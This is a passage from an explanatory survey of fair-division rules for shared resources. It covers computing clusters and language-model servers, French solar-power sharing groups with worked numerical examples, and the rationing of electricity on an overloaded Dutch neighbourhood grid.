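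Vuppalapati and colleagues illustrate this with three users, A, B and C, who each have a fair share of 2 units per round and want 10 units in total over five rounds. Most of C's demand comes in the last two rounds. Under the static rule, A receives 10 units in total and C receives 5. With α at one half, everyone is guaranteed 1 unit per round. By the fourth round, C has 11 credits, while A has 6 and B has 7, so C receives all 3 units beyond the guarantees. In the fifth round, A, B and C receive 1, 2 and 3 units, and every user ends up with 8 in total. In tests on real workloads, Karma reduced the disparity in performance between users by a factor of up to about 2.4 compared with the static rule, with the same average performance.

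When α is 0, Karma is the dynamic max-min rule, and Vuppalapati and colleagues proved their guarantees only for that case. A user never gains by overstating their needs. Understating them can raise the user's total by at most half, and only if the user knows everyone's future demands. A wrong guess can divide that total by (n + 2)/2, where n is the number of users, so with four users it can fall to a third. With α at 0, Karma lacks sharing incentives, as the dynamic rule does. Setting α to 1 provides them, but Zahedi and Freeman find that Karma still does not always give lenders priority in getting their units back.

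Their own condition, credit fairness, states what that priority requires. A rule is credit fair if it is possible to keep an account for each user, starting at zero, that satisfies five conditions in every round:

1. Users who benefit by less than their endowment never lose credits, and gain at most the shortfall. Users who benefit by more never gain credits, and lose at most the excess.
2. If the other users together benefit by more than they contributed, the user who made this possible earns at least that many credits.
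3. The sum of all balances never rises.
4. Users who are not in debt receive at least their endowment if they want that much. Users in debt are guaranteed their endowment minus what they owe.
5. Nobody receives more than their endowment plus their balance while another user wants more and has less than their own endowment plus balance.

Users who contribute are rewarded here with a right to recover past loans, whereas energy-sharing schemes can pay them in money. Zahedi and Freeman prove that if such a rule is also Pareto efficient, it must have sharing incentives. A user's benefit so far plus their credit balance is always at least the benefit they would have had alone. Users can get less from a round than they would have had alone only if they are in debt, and they never lose more than they owe. After such a round their balance is still zero or negative, so their benefit without the credits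 must be at least what they would have had alone.

LendRecoup meets all five conditions. When the pool covers all demands, every user gets what they asked for. When it does not, the procedure is as follows:

1. Calculate each user's claim, which is their endowment plus their credit balance, or zero if that is negative.
2. Cap each user's demand at their claim. If the capped demands add up to more than the pool, divide it by water-filling, with the caps as limits and allocations rising in proportion to endowments.
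3. If the capped demands leave something over, meet them in full and give the rest to users who want more, starting with those whose cumulative allocation is smallest relative to their endowment.
4. Add each user's endowment to their balance and subtract their allocation.

In the three-round example, users 1 and 2 each borrow half a unit in each of the first two rounds. They enter the last round with balances of −1, so their claims are zero. User 3 has a balance of 2 and a claim of 3, so user 3 receives the whole pool and all three balances return to zero.

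### How hiding a need can pay

LendRecoup cannot be strategyproof. Zahedi and Freeman prove that no anonymous rule is credit fair, Pareto efficient and strategyproof. A rule is anonymous if swapping two users' reports swaps their allocations. Their proof uses five rounds in which three users each contribute 1 unit. The conditions determine how the pool is divided, so the allocations below hold for every such rule.

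| User | True demand by round | Allocations if user 1 is honest | Allocations if user 1 reports 0 in round 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 2, 0, 0, 3 | 1, 1, 0, 0, 2 (total 4) | 0, 1.5, 0, 0, 3 (total 4.5) |
| 2 | 3, 0, 1, 1, 2 | 2, 0, 1, 1, 1 (total 5) | 3, 0, 1, 1, 0 (total 5) |
| 3 | 0, 2, 2, 2, 0 | 0, 2, 2, 2, 0 (total 6) | 0, 1.5, 2, 2, 0 (total 5.5) |

User 1 hides a need for 1 unit in round 1, lends the unit to user 2, and earns a credit. In round 2, users 1 and 3 have identical records, so an anonymous rule must give them 1.5 units each. If user 1 had been honest, only user 3 would have had a credit, and user 3 would have received 2 of the 3 units.

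User 1 benefits from the lie again in round 5. User 2 has borrowed more and still owes 1 unit, so user 2's claim is zero and user 1 takes the whole pool. User 1 gives up 1 unit in round 1, then gains half a unit in round 2 and 1 unit in round 5. The loss falls on user 3, who had no part in the deception.

Any two of the three properties are compatible. The static rule is strategyproof and Pareto efficient. Giving every user exactly their endowment in every round is strategyproof and credit fair, but wastes whatever they do not need. LendRecoup is credit fair and Pareto efficient. It is also online strategyproof, a weaker protection under which a user who has been honest so far cannot increase their benefit in the current round by lying in that round. In the proof, user 1 immediately loses a unit by lying and benefits only because of what the others happen to want later. A manager who cannot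 predict those demands would be taking a risk by lying. It is not known whether a rule that treats users differently by name could have all three properties.

### The same simulation under two baselines

Zahedi and Freeman compared the four rules on demands from a Google cluster of about 12,500 machines, recorded over roughly a month in 2011. They ran 50 repetitions, each with 50 users and 500 rounds of 15 minutes, and set α to 0.5 for Karma. Each user's endowment was their average demand for processors. The simulated users reported their demands honestly, so the results do not show how much harm lying would do.

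All four rules produced the same total benefit and differed only in who received it. Each rule is Pareto efficient, so in every round it either meets all demands or allocates the whole pool to users who can use it. The table gives averages over the repetitions, and "benefit alone" is what a user would have had with only their own endowment.

| Measure | Static | Dynamic | Karma | LendRecoup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
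| Users who lose by sharing | 0% | 35.8% | 36.5% | 0% |
| Smallest benefit relative to benefit alone | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 1.00 |
| Min-max ratio of benefit / endowment | 0.08 | 0.40 | 0.39 | 0.26 |
| Min-max ratio of benefit / benefit alone | 0.018 | 0.010 | 0.011 | 0.013 |
| Smallest / median, using benefit / endowment | 0.08 | 0.42 | 0.41 | 0.26 |
| Smallest / median, using benefit / benefit alone | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.87 |

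About 36 per cent of users lost by sharing under the dynamic rule, but even the worst-affected user kept, on average, 96 per cent of the benefit they would have had alone. A loss this small might not drive anyone out of a cluster that also saves them the trouble of running their own machines, though LendRecoup shows that the loss is avoidable.

The static rule has the worst min-max ratio when the analyst divides benefits by endowments, and the best when the analyst divides them by the benefit each user would get alone. The three-round example shows how this can happen. All endowments are equal, so benefits of (4, 4, 1) under the static rule have a ratio of 0.25, and benefits of (3, 3, 3) under LendRecoup have a ratio of 1. The users would get benefits of (3, 3, 1) alone. Dividing by these gives (1.33, 1.33, 1) under the static rule, a ratio of 0.75, and (1, 1, 3) under LendRecoup, a ratio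 of 0.33.

User 3 causes the reversal because their demand comes in one burst. They contribute as much as the others but could do little with a small private cluster. The static rule serves them badly relative to their contribution, but no worse than working alone would. LendRecoup improves so much on what they could do alone that everyone else seems to fall behind when gains are measured against that baseline.

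Zahedi and Freeman leave the cause of the gap in their simulation to future work, noting only that the ratio based on endowments is sensitive to users with consistently low demands. This sensitivity probably doesn't explain the whole gap. They set each endowment to the user's average demand, so benefit divided by endowment is proportional to the fraction of the user's demand that the cluster met. The cluster would have met nearly all of a low but steady demand.

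The figures fit the explanation from bursts better. The smallest benefit relative to benefit alone is 1.00 under the static rule and 0.96 under the dynamic rule. That difference is far too small to explain the ratio's drop from 0.018 to 0.010, so most of the drop must come from the largest value. Dividing the averages suggests that the biggest winner had roughly 55 times their benefit alone under the static rule and nearly 100 times under the dynamic rule. When the median replaces the largest value, the four rules score almost the same, between 0.83 and 0.87. With endowments as the baseline, the same replacement changes almost nothing, so the static rule's low score on that baseline does reflect a poorly served user.

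The ratio based on benefit alone also had a standard deviation of about 0.01 between repetitions, as large as the gap between the best and worst rules. An operator who worries that users will leave would learn more from how many users lose and how much they lose. If the aim is for equal contributors to get equal service, the operator should divide benefits by endowments. On that measure, the dynamic rule does best and LendRecoup comes third, just over halfway from the static rule to the dynamic one.

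### Clients of a language-model server

Max-min sharing has also spread to servers that run large language models for many clients. Sheng, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Fairness in Serving Large Language Models*, measure service in tokens, the pieces of text that a model reads and writes, and give written tokens more weight because they take longer to process. Their Virtual Token Counter keeps a running total for each client and next admits a request from the waiting client with the lowest total. If two clients always have requests waiting, the difference in service between them stays below a fixed limit, however long this continues. When a client returns after a quiet period, the scheduler raises their total to at least the lowest total among the waiting clients, so nobody can save up credit as they could under Karma or LendRecoup. *Locality-aware Fair Scheduling in LLM Serving* (2025)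 keeps approximate max-min fairness while favouring requests that can reuse stored computations. *Equinox* (2025) adds a second counter, because equal numbers of tokens can involve very different delays and hardware use. *Token Latency Fairness* (2026) sets a deadline for each token to protect clients who use less than their fair share from delays caused by heavier users. Wang and Buyya (2026), in *Preserving Admission Responsibility in Multi-Tenant Large Language Model Prefix Caches*, make past use count again by charging a lasting debt to groups of clients that fill the shared store of reusable computations. In their largest reported improvement, a group that others had crowded out found 84.87 per cent of what it needed in the store, up from 4.92 per cent.

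## Households sharing solar power in France

French law lets neighbours share the output of solar panels through collective self-consumption. A household with surplus power sells it to others in its group for more than the grid would pay, and the buyers pay less than their usual supplier charges. Credit schemes in computing clusters repay lenders with capacity later, but members of a solar group settle in money, so dividing the electricity also divides the savings on their bills.

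Selling to the grid has become much less attractive. Couraud and colleagues report that the guaranteed price for surplus power fell from 12.69 cents per kilowatt-hour for installations registered in 2024 to 4 cents for those registered in 2025. They count 883 sharing communities created since 2021, with an average of 10 consumers and 2 producers each.

### Sharing after the fact

Each group sets up a legal body to organise it and sign an agreement with the grid operator, which is Enedis in most of France. The agreement states the sharing key, which is the rule for dividing the power. According to a briefing from the research network Réseau EDEN.i (2022), the key can be static, dynamic or proportional to consumption. In September 2023, Enedis revised its procedures after introducing a key called "full dynamique" (Enedis, 2023).

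The process repeats every month:

1. Members produce and use electricity as they normally would.
2. At the end of the month, the grid operator sends the organising body each member's meter readings for every 15 minutes.
3. For each 15-minute period, the organising body divides the surplus from members with panels among the members who were drawing power at the time.
4. The operator adjusts its records. Suppliers then bill members for the power that came from the grid, and members pay one another for the rest.

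Sharing changes the bills but not the flow of electricity. It cannot move power between periods, so a household that uses nothing at noon cannot receive any of the noon surplus. The amount to share in a period is the total surplus or the total demand, whichever is smaller.

Buyers still pay network charges on shared power, but they avoid their supplier's energy price and the taxes on it, including an excise duty of about 3 cents per kilowatt-hour. Households selling power from their roofs don't owe that duty either, because it applies only to sellers whose installations exceed 1 megawatt. Part of the members' gain is therefore tax revenue that the state loses, and a calculation of total benefit that counts only members omits this loss.

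Suppose a buyer's supplier charges 16 cents per kilowatt-hour for energy and taxes, and the seller would get 4 cents from the grid. In Couraud and colleagues' model, the local price is halfway between the two, at 10 cents, so each shared kilowatt-hour saves the buyer 6 cents and earns the seller an extra 6 cents. If the seller has an older contract that pays 12.69 cents, the halfway price is about 14.3 cents and each side gains less than 2 cents.

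When there are several buyers and sellers, the model averages the lowest supplier price among the buyers and the highest grid price among the sellers. Nobody loses by sharing if the local price is below what every buyer would otherwise pay and above what every seller would otherwise receive. A household's annual benefit is the fall in its electricity bill, counting any extra income from sales.

### Four ways to divide six kilowatt-hours

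Suppose members with panels have 6 kilowatt-hours to spare in one period, and three other households want 1, 3 and 6. The simplest static key entitles each household to a third, or 2 kilowatt-hours. The first household can use only 1, so the remaining kilowatt-hour goes to the grid for 4 cents although two neighbours wanted it. The four rules that Couraud and colleagues compared all avoid this waste.

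| Rule | Household wanting 1 | Household wanting 3 | Household wanting 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pro rata | 0.6 | 1.8 | 3.6 |
| Water-filling | 1 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Water-filling with priority, if the first household has received least so far and the third most | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Double auction, if the third household has the most expensive supplier | 0 | 0 | 6 |

The pro rata rule divides power in proportion to demand, so here each household gets 60 per cent of what it wants. The min-max ratio is 1 for the share of demand met and 0.17 for kilowatt-hours received. The rule is the grid operator's default, and Takhi, Atayi and colleagues report in *The social contract of energy sharing communities* that the vast majority of French groups use it because it is simple to administer.

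Water-filling, which energy researchers call glass-filling, starts with an equal split of 2 each. The first household needs only 1, so the other two split the spare 1 and get 2.5 each. *Energy Sharing Under Uncertainty* (Ospina Lopez, 2026) lists the same procedure as the "cascade" rule. Some groups mix methods. The Soleil d'Aubange community in Belgium, for example, shares power equally in two rounds and then divides the rest pro rata.

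Water-filling with priority also accounts for past allocations. In each period, it serves households in order, starting with the one that has received the least shared power so far that year, and meets each household's demand before moving to the next. Tied households share by plain water-filling. In the table, the first two households get all they want and the third gets the remaining 2. If the third household had received the least so far, it would have got all 6.

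The priority rule is a rougher version of the dynamic max-min rule for computing clusters, which equalises cumulative totals as far as demand allows. Suppose the three households have received 100, 100.5 and 101 kilowatt-hours. The dynamic rule would give them 1, 2.75 and 2.25 in this period, which leaves the second and third households level at 103.25. The priority rule gives them 1, 3 and 2, so the second household overtakes the third. Because a year contains many short periods, later ones can correct most of these overshoots.

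The dynamic rule could leave a cluster user worse off than if they had worked alone. Low priority does less harm in a solar group, because members with panels use their own power first and share only the surplus. A household with low priority buys from its supplier or sells to the grid, as it would have done without the group.

In the double auction, consumers with the highest supplier prices receive shared power first, and producers with the lowest grid prices sell first. Water-filling again settles ties. The computer uses each household's ordinary tariff as its bid. If the household wanting 6 pays its supplier 20 cents and the others pay 16, it receives all the shared power. The others get nothing in that period, even if they have received little before.

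### An old rule for dividing an estate

Water-filling is also a long-established way to divide an estate that is too small to pay every claim in full. Economists call it the constrained equal awards rule. Each claimant receives their full claim or a common amount λ, whichever is smaller, and λ is set so that the awards add up to the estate. With an estate of 6 and claims of 1, 3 and 6, λ is 2.5.

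The pro rata rule is the best-known alternative. A third rule equalises losses instead of awards. The claims exceed the estate by 4, but the first claimant cannot lose an equal share of 1.33 because their claim is only 1. They therefore lose 1 and the other two lose 1.5 each, which leaves awards of 0, 1.5 and 4.5. The pro rata division here lies between equal awards, which favour those with small claims, and equal losses, which favour those with large ones.

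A household's claim in a solar group is only the amount of electricity it was using, whereas a claim on an estate is usually a debt or a legacy. The pro rata rule is therefore harder to defend here than for creditors, who have lost money in proportion to what they lent. A household that uses twice as much electricity has not given the group anything for its larger share, though it might need the power more, for example because more people live there.

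Households can also change their claims by moving some of their use to sunny hours. If the third household heats its water at midday and so wants 8 kilowatt-hours instead of 6, the pro rata rule gives it 4 instead of 3.6, and the other households' shares fall to 0.5 and 1.5. Under water-filling, the third household would still get 2.5.

If all three households double their midday demand, the pro rata shares go back to 0.6, 1.8 and 3.6. No household gains any shared power, and the group draws 10 more kilowatt-hours from the grid at midday. Takhi and colleagues found this kind of effect when they modelled a French group whose members each pursue their own mix of financial, environmental and self-sufficiency goals. The pro rata rule systematically favoured larger consumers and could lead members to use power at the same hours, which produced midday peaks in demand. A rule they call Rawlsian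 minimax suppressed this rebound in demand, kept local use of solar power high and spread the benefits more fairly by their indicators.

*Sharing rules and the promotion of energy communities* (2026) compares established rules against five criteria: efficiency, fairness, resistance to manipulation, a guarantee that nobody loses by taking part, and replacement monotonicity. Replacement monotonicity means that if a change in one member's demand gives that member more, nobody else gets more as a result. The paper finds that no established rule fully meets all five criteria, and proposes a weighted form of constrained equal awards that does.

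The weights make some households' shares rise faster than others'. If the third household has twice the weight of each of the others, the three households receive 1, 1.67 and 3.33 of the 6 kilowatt-hours. A group could set weights by investment or by the number of people in each home. The formula is easy to run on a small computer, but members still have to agree on the weights, which may revive the dispute the rule was meant to settle.

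### Measuring contribution

None of these divisions shows how much each member contributed to the savings. The most common standard for that is the Shapley value, from cooperative game theory. A member's Shapley value is the average amount that member adds to the group's savings on joining, taken over every order in which the members could have joined.

Suppose a group has one producer and two interchangeable consumers, A and B. Either consumer can use all the power, so the producer and one consumer together save 6 euros, and the total is the same if both consumers join. No other combination saves anything.

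| Order of joining | Producer adds | A adds | B adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Producer, A, B | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| Producer, B, A | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| A, producer, B | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| A, B, producer | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| B, producer, A | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| B, A, producer | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | 4 | 1 | 1 |

The Shapley value gives the producer 4 and consumers A and B 1 each, while an equal split would give each of the three 2. The producer gets more because there are no savings without it, whereas each consumer can replace the other. An egalitarian could object that A and B have done nothing to deserve less than the Shapley share of 3 that either would get as the only consumer.

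Under either division, some members would gain by leaving. The producer and A could save 6 euros without B, but together they receive only 5 under the Shapley shares and 4 under the equal split. The only division that gives no pair a reason to leave is 6 euros for the producer and nothing for the consumers, which has a min-max ratio of 0. The nucleolus, which Ospina Lopez lists as another game-theoretic sharing rule, selects this division because it minimizes the largest grievance of any subgroup.

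The Shapley shares also depend on the baseline and on who counts as a participant. EnergyCommunity.jl's *Fair benefit allocation*, the guide to a software package for planning energy communities, defines a group's benefit as its gain compared with not cooperating. Each member receives their Shapley share of that gain on top of what they would have had without cooperation. The package can include an aggregator, a company that manages the group, and in its typical setting a group without the aggregator saves nothing. Adding such a company to the example reduces the producer's share by 1.5 euros, to 2.5 euros, because the company is now equally indispensable. The company also receives 2.5 euros, and each consumer receives 0.5 euros.

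*Fair Cost Allocation in Energy Communities Under Forecast Uncertainty* shows that when forecasts are inaccurate, the Shapley value can disadvantage members who provide flexibility, for instance by shifting when they use power. It also finds that its conditions for fairness under uncertainty can't all be fully met together, so a group that does better on one may have to do worse on another.

The calculation grows quickly with the size of the group. Twenty households can form more than a million subgroups, and an exact calculation requires the savings of each. A common shortcut measures only what the group would lose if one member left, but it still requires a separate simulation for every member.

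Couraud and colleagues propose a cheaper measure that needs only the meter readings. In each period, they compare a member's net export, Eᵢ, with the combined net export of everyone else, E₋ᵢ. Imports count as negative exports. The member's contribution is

Cᵢ = Σ [ −sign(Eᵢ) × min(|Eᵢ|, |E₋ᵢ|) × E₋ᵢ ],

where the sum covers all the periods in the year. Members who export when the others are short, or import when the others have a surplus, earn credit. Those who add to a surplus or a shortage lose credit. The minimum stops a member from earning more by exporting or importing more than the others can match. The ideal shares in the meritocratic index are proportional to these contributions.

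This measure can differ a lot from the Shapley value. Suppose in the example the producer exports 6 kilowatt-hours, each consumer wants 6, and each shared kilowatt-hour saves 1 euro. The producer's contribution is 6 × 12 = 72. Without A, the producer's exports and B's demand cancel out, so A's contribution is 0, and B's is 0 for the same reason. The ideal shares are 6, 0 and 0, compared with Shapley shares of 4, 1 and 1.

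The formula also favours large members, because it multiplies one amount of energy by another. If each consumer wants only 3 kilowatt-hours, the contributions are 36, 9 and 9, and the ideal shares are 4, 1 and 1 euros, compared with Shapley shares of 3, 1.5 and 1.5. If two producers export 3 kilowatt-hours each instead of one exporting 6, all four members have the same contribution. The producers' combined share then falls from 4 euros to 3, although the group produces, uses and saves as much as before.

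Suppose a single producer supplies the 6 kilowatt-hours in the period with demands of 1, 3 and 6. Its contribution is 60, and the three consumers' contributions are −3, −1 and 4, respectively. Without the household that wants 1, the others are 3 kilowatt-hours short, so the formula counts its small demand as making a shortage worse. Without the household that wants 6, the others have 2 to spare, so the biggest consumer gets credit for using the surplus, even though its demand is the main reason the group is short of power.

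The households in this example would save 72 cents in total at the earlier prices. The ideal shares are 72 cents for the producer, −3.6 and −1.2 for the first two consumers, and 4.8 for the third. Under every sharing rule, the halfway price gives the producer 36 cents, half the ideal. That gap makes up most of the meritocratic index, which is 21.1 cents under the pro rata rule, 20.9 under water-filling and 21.3 under the priority rule. A group that wanted to match the ideal shares would need to change the price, since changing the sharing rule has very little effect on the index here.

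One period is not a fair test of a measure intended for a whole year, because a small consumer who loses credit in shortages can earn it back on bright afternoons when the group has power to spare. In a rule that rewards merit, merit here means the timing and size of a household's exports and imports, and doesn't include the money spent on panels or any effort to organise the group.

### A simulated year

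Couraud and colleagues tested the four rules on 50 randomly generated communities of 20 households, each at five levels of solar uptake from 0 to 80 per cent, 250 cases in all. They drew the households from 200 consumption records collected by Thames Valley Vision, a British project, and took the solar output from a plant in south-east France. Each home with panels had 3 kilowatts of capacity, and 30 per cent of the panels were new and earned the reduced grid price of 4 cents. Households did not shift their electricity use to other times, so the simulation could not show the midday crowding that Takhi and colleagues found.

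Average savings peaked at 12 per cent of the yearly bill, when 40 per cent of households had panels. Beyond that point, fewer neighbours needed to buy power.

Water-filling with priority had the highest Jain index and the highest min-max ratio. The double auction and the pro rata rule did better on the meritocratic index. Plain water-filling came between them on both kinds of measure, and the study recommends it as a compromise. The total benefit was similar under all four rules.

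Couraud and colleagues say the totals are similar because the utilitarian measure covers only the community as a whole. A fuller explanation is that, in each period, households share the same amount of electricity under all four rules. If all buyers pay the same supplier price and all sellers receive the same grid price, each shared kilowatt-hour is worth the same to the group, whoever gets it. At the earlier prices, 6 shared kilowatt-hours are worth 72 cents under any of the four rules.

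This equality may not hold when tariffs differ. If the household wanting 6 kilowatt-hours pays its supplier 20 cents for each and the others pay 16, the auction produces 96 cents of benefit, the pro rata rule 86.4, water-filling 82 and the priority rule 80. The choice of seller can matter even more when the group has a surplus, because a seller on the new contract gives up 4 cents per kilowatt-hour and one on the 2024 contract gives up 12.69. The simulation included both kinds of difference, and the totals over a year were still close. The price of fairness might be larger in groups with more varied contracts.

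Static keys, by contrast, can leave power unshared. Ospina Lopez compared five sharing rules for Guzmán Renovable, a solar community of 14 members in the Spanish province of Burgos. The dynamic rules, which adjust to actual consumption, led to more local use of solar power and avoided more emissions than the static ones. The community's own rule, which gives each member a fixed share in proportion to what they paid for the panels, scored worst on every criterion, including equity.

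The equity score does not show that the members were treated unfairly, since those with larger shares had paid for them. The poor efficiency results are harder to justify, because power that one member cannot use may be useful to another. Spanish guidance allows only shares that members declare in advance, either constant or set for each hour of the year, so the community could not simply adopt the better rules.

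Ospina Lopez also repeated the comparison over many artificial years, built from 21 years of solar records and six years of consumption records. Equity varied much more from year to year than efficiency did. This is a reason for caution about Couraud and colleagues' ranking, which comes from one year of data. However, they used 50 random communities at each level of uptake, so the ranking is less likely to reflect the peculiarities of a single group.

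### Euros, percentages and the worst-off household

In Couraud and colleagues' simulation, small consumers saved more as a percentage of their bills and large consumers saved more in euros. The choice between percentages and euros also affects which division counts as equal.

Suppose one household has a yearly bill of 500 euros and saves 80, while another has a bill of 2,000 and saves 200. The first saves 16 per cent of its bill and the second 10 per cent. Splitting the 280 euros more equally would widen the gap in percentages. If each household saved 140 euros, the first would save 28 per cent and the second 7 per cent. For both to save the same percentage, 11.2, the first would have to save 56 euros and the second 224.

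The study computes its fairness indices in euros. The rule with the best equality scores, water-filling with priority, also gave small consumers the highest percentage savings at uptakes of up to 40 per cent. A group whose members compare percentages might therefore see that rule as the least equal of the four. Ospina Lopez's list of sharing rules includes one for such a group, which requires every member to save the same percentage. It also includes one for groups that compare euros, which makes the smallest individual saving as large as possible.

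Couraud and colleagues cite Rawls but report the min-max ratio rather than the smallest benefit. The totals were similar, so the rule with the highest ratio probably also had a high minimum, but confirming this would require knowing the smallest saving in euros.

The household with the smallest saving might not be disadvantaged. A home with solar panels on a 2024 contract gains little from sharing because it already earns 12.69 cents for every kilowatt-hour it exports. A poor household without panels might save much more and still struggle to pay its bill. Couraud and colleagues describe a need-based measure that would weight each saving by the household's circumstances, but they could not calculate it because they had no data on income or energy poverty.

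Dynge and Cali (2025), in *Distributive energy justice in local electricity markets*, tested whether popular fairness indicators can be trusted. They defined distributive justice, then applied the indicators to simulated markets based on the consumption of real Norwegian households. According to *A Fair, Flexible, Zero-Waste Digital Electricity Market* (2025), a doctoral thesis that summarises their work, some widely used indicators rated clearly unequal outcomes as fair, and indicators also penalised outcomes consistent with reasonable principles of justice. Dynge and Cali proposed adjustments and argued that analysts should choose a definition of justice before choosing an indicator.

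The Jain index and the Gini coefficient can both be close to their values for perfect equality, 1 and 0, even when one household is neglected. If 19 of 20 households save the same amount and the last saves nothing, the Jain index is 0.95 and the Gini coefficient is 0.05.

In *Fair Allocation of Energy in Peer-To-Community Local Energy Markets*, Norbu, Couraud and colleagues propose another algorithm for dividing shared energy that aims to spread the financial benefits fairly.

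### Equality by leaving people out

All of the measures so far apply to a given list of members. But groups can choose whom to admit, and a group of similar households will score well on equality under almost any rule.

In *The Price of Fairness in Energy Community Formation*, Derzbach, Dhakal and Flath studied this choice for German communities where electricity prices vary over time. In their model, a provider considers candidates one at a time and estimates how each would affect the costs of buying power, of the worst periods and of carbon emissions. Candidates who would make the results worse face a surcharge that leads them to stay away. The provider never formally rejects anyone, which Derzbach and colleagues say is in line with European rules against discrimination, but households that cannot afford the surcharge are still excluded.

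They then used the Gini coefficient to limit how unequal the members' costs could be. With no limit, the community had 41 members. When they required a coefficient of zero, which means equal costs for everyone, the community shrank to 8 members and the cost of buying power rose by 8 per cent. This is useful evidence because de Carvalho and colleagues found that few studies of local electricity grids calculate the price of fairness.

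The limit applied only to inequality among members, so leaving out a household with unusual costs was one way to meet it. If the 8 remaining members each gain the same amount and the other 33 households gain nothing, the Jain index among members is 1 and the Gini coefficient is 0. Across all 41 households, the Jain index is about 0.20, the Gini coefficient is about 0.80 and the smallest benefit is zero. The 8 per cent also leaves out the excluded households' losses, unless it includes their bills.

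The max-min rule can favour excluding households if the analyst counts only group members, because removing the household with the smallest benefit raises the minimum. The rule gives no reason to exclude anyone if the analyst fixes the list of households in advance and counts those outside the group as gaining nothing.

Removing the limit on inequality doesn't guarantee an open community either. Derzbach and colleagues point out that choosing members to maximise local use of solar power and cut emissions favours homes with large panels and batteries, and systematically excludes households with few assets. A provider who wants both wide membership and equal costs could ask some members to pay others. The local price in the French scheme already shifts some money between members. Lowering it from 10 cents towards 4 would move up to 6 cents per kilowatt-hour from a seller on the new contract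 to the buyers, without removing anyone from the group or changing how much electricity it shares.

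## Households cut back on an overloaded Dutch grid

When a neighbourhood grid reaches its limits, the operator may have to reduce how much electricity some households draw or export, and must then decide how to divide the cuts. A solar-sharing group, by contrast, divides savings, and its members can use as much electricity as before.

Heat pumps, electric cars and solar panels are putting Dutch neighbourhood grids under growing strain. Van Herk, Uleman and colleagues report in *Verzwaringsopgave laagspanningsnetten* (2026) that grid operators cannot reinforce them fast enough. By 2050 the country will need almost 50,000 more neighbourhood substations, an increase of about half. In June, Nieuws.nl's *Energiesector stuurt stroomverbruik huishoudens naar daluren* (2026) reported that operators and energy suppliers would work together to steer households away from peak hours. In November the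 government asked people to run washing machines and dishwashers outside the peak hours of 4 to 9 p.m., according to Hart van Nederland's *Wasje draaien?* (2026).

In *Group fairness in power systems computation*, De Winkel, Verdaasdonk and colleagues (2026) simulated a grid operator that can impose cuts rather than make requests that people can ignore. They compared three methods of choosing the cuts.

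### Three methods for dividing a cut

The simulated grid has 55 nodes, or connection points, and resembles the real grid in the Dutch neighbourhood that supplied the data on electricity use and solar output in 2019. For each 15-minute period, a program checks for two problems. A transformer overload occurs when the households together draw or export more than 35 kilowatts. A voltage violation occurs when the voltage somewhere on the grid differs from its normal level by more than 5 per cent. Heavy use lowers the voltage, and solar exports raise it.

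To solve either problem, the operator can reduce a household's demand to a guaranteed minimum of 1 kilowatt, or its solar exports to zero. The three methods differ in what they minimise:

- The smallest-total method, which the study calls minimal intervention, minimises the sum of all cuts. A kilowatt of lost demand counts the same as a kilowatt of lost solar exports.
- The proportional method brings every cut as close as possible to the same fraction of the household's power, with separate calculations for consumers and exporters. The study calls this proportional fairness, but it has nothing to do with the rule that maximises the sum of logarithms.
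- The min-max method has two stages. It first finds the lowest ceiling M for which the grid can stay within its limits without any cut above M. It then minimises the total of all cuts while keeping each one at or below M.

Suppose three households draw 1.5, 4.5 and 9 kilowatts from a transformer that can supply only 12, so the operator has to cut 3.

| Method | Household drawing 1.5 | Household drawing 4.5 | Household drawing 9 |
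|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest total | any cuts that add up to 3 | | |
| Proportional | 0.3 | 0.9 | 1.8 |
| Min-max | 0.5 | 1.25 | 1.25 |

The first household can lose only 0.5 kW before it reaches its guaranteed 1 kW, so under the min-max method the other two split the remaining 2.5 kW of cuts. The method is the equal-losses rule for dividing an estate, with a guaranteed minimum.

The smallest-total method does not determine who loses power here, because taking all 3 kilowatts from the second household gives the same total as spreading the cut over all three households. The study's model leaves out cable losses, so such ties arise in any overload where no other limit matters, and the optimisation software breaks them arbitrarily.

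The proportional formula penalises departures from equal fractions but not the size of the fraction. It therefore gives a 10 per cent cut in everyone's solar exports the same score as a 50 per cent cut, provided that both keep the grid within its limits. The operator could cut more than necessary.

The second stage of the min-max method prevents this waste, but it does not make the method equivalent to leximin. Suppose a fourth household must lose 4 kilowatts to relieve its own cable, and the other three must still lose 3 kilowatts between them. The first stage sets the ceiling at 4. The second stage then allows any division of the 3 kilowatts, including one that takes them all from one household. Leximin would also minimize the second-largest cut, again giving 0.5, 1.25 and 1.25.

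### Results on the Jain index and the Gini coefficient

In the main scenario, the program found 3,804 voltage violations and 168 transformer overloads over the year. De Winkel and colleagues recorded how much energy each household went without, how long its supply was reduced and how much compensation it received. The first two measures count only cuts in demand, because households lose money, not comfort, when their solar exports are cut.

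| Measure | Smallest total | Proportional | Min-max |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jain index, energy not supplied | 0.08 | 0.14 | 0.20 |
| Jain index, interruption time | 0.13 | 0.27 | 0.26 |
| Jain index, compensation | 0.22 | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| Gini coefficient, energy not supplied | 0.88 | 0.75 | 0.72 |
| Gini coefficient, interruption time | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.66 |
| Gini coefficient, compensation | 0.74 | 0.69 | 0.71 |

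The smallest-total method is the least equal in every row. Its Jain index for energy is 0.08, the same as if 4 of 50 households shared the whole loss equally and the other 46 lost nothing. The min-max method's index is 0.20, the same as if 10 of the 50 shared the loss equally.

Even 0.20 is low for a method meant to spread burdens. The method minimises the largest cut in each 15-minute period without considering earlier cuts, so a household that often draws a lot at busy times loses power repeatedly. *Max-min fairness for demand side management under high RES penetration* (2020) instead minimises the time the worst-off user spends with unmet demand.

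The proportional and min-max methods also increased the total energy not supplied and the total interruption time. They are more equal partly because they cut supply to households that the smallest-total method would not have cut. Total compensation was nearly the same under the smallest-total and min-max methods, so the extra cost was small. Cable losses ranged from 272 kilowatt-hours with min-max to 319 with proportional cuts, a difference worth about 14 euros a year for the whole neighbourhood at 30 cents per kilowatt-hour.

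### Households with and without solar panels

Solar panels are more common among richer households. De Winkel and colleagues take the moral position that operators should at least avoid widening existing gaps, so they also compared the two groups. Their measure is demographic parity, which researchers often use to check algorithms for unequal treatment:

parity = share of households with panels that have a good outcome / share of households without panels that have a good outcome.

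A value of 1 means that the two groups do equally well, and a value above 1 favours households with panels. (The study's printed formula has the groups the other way up, but its text interprets the values in this way.)

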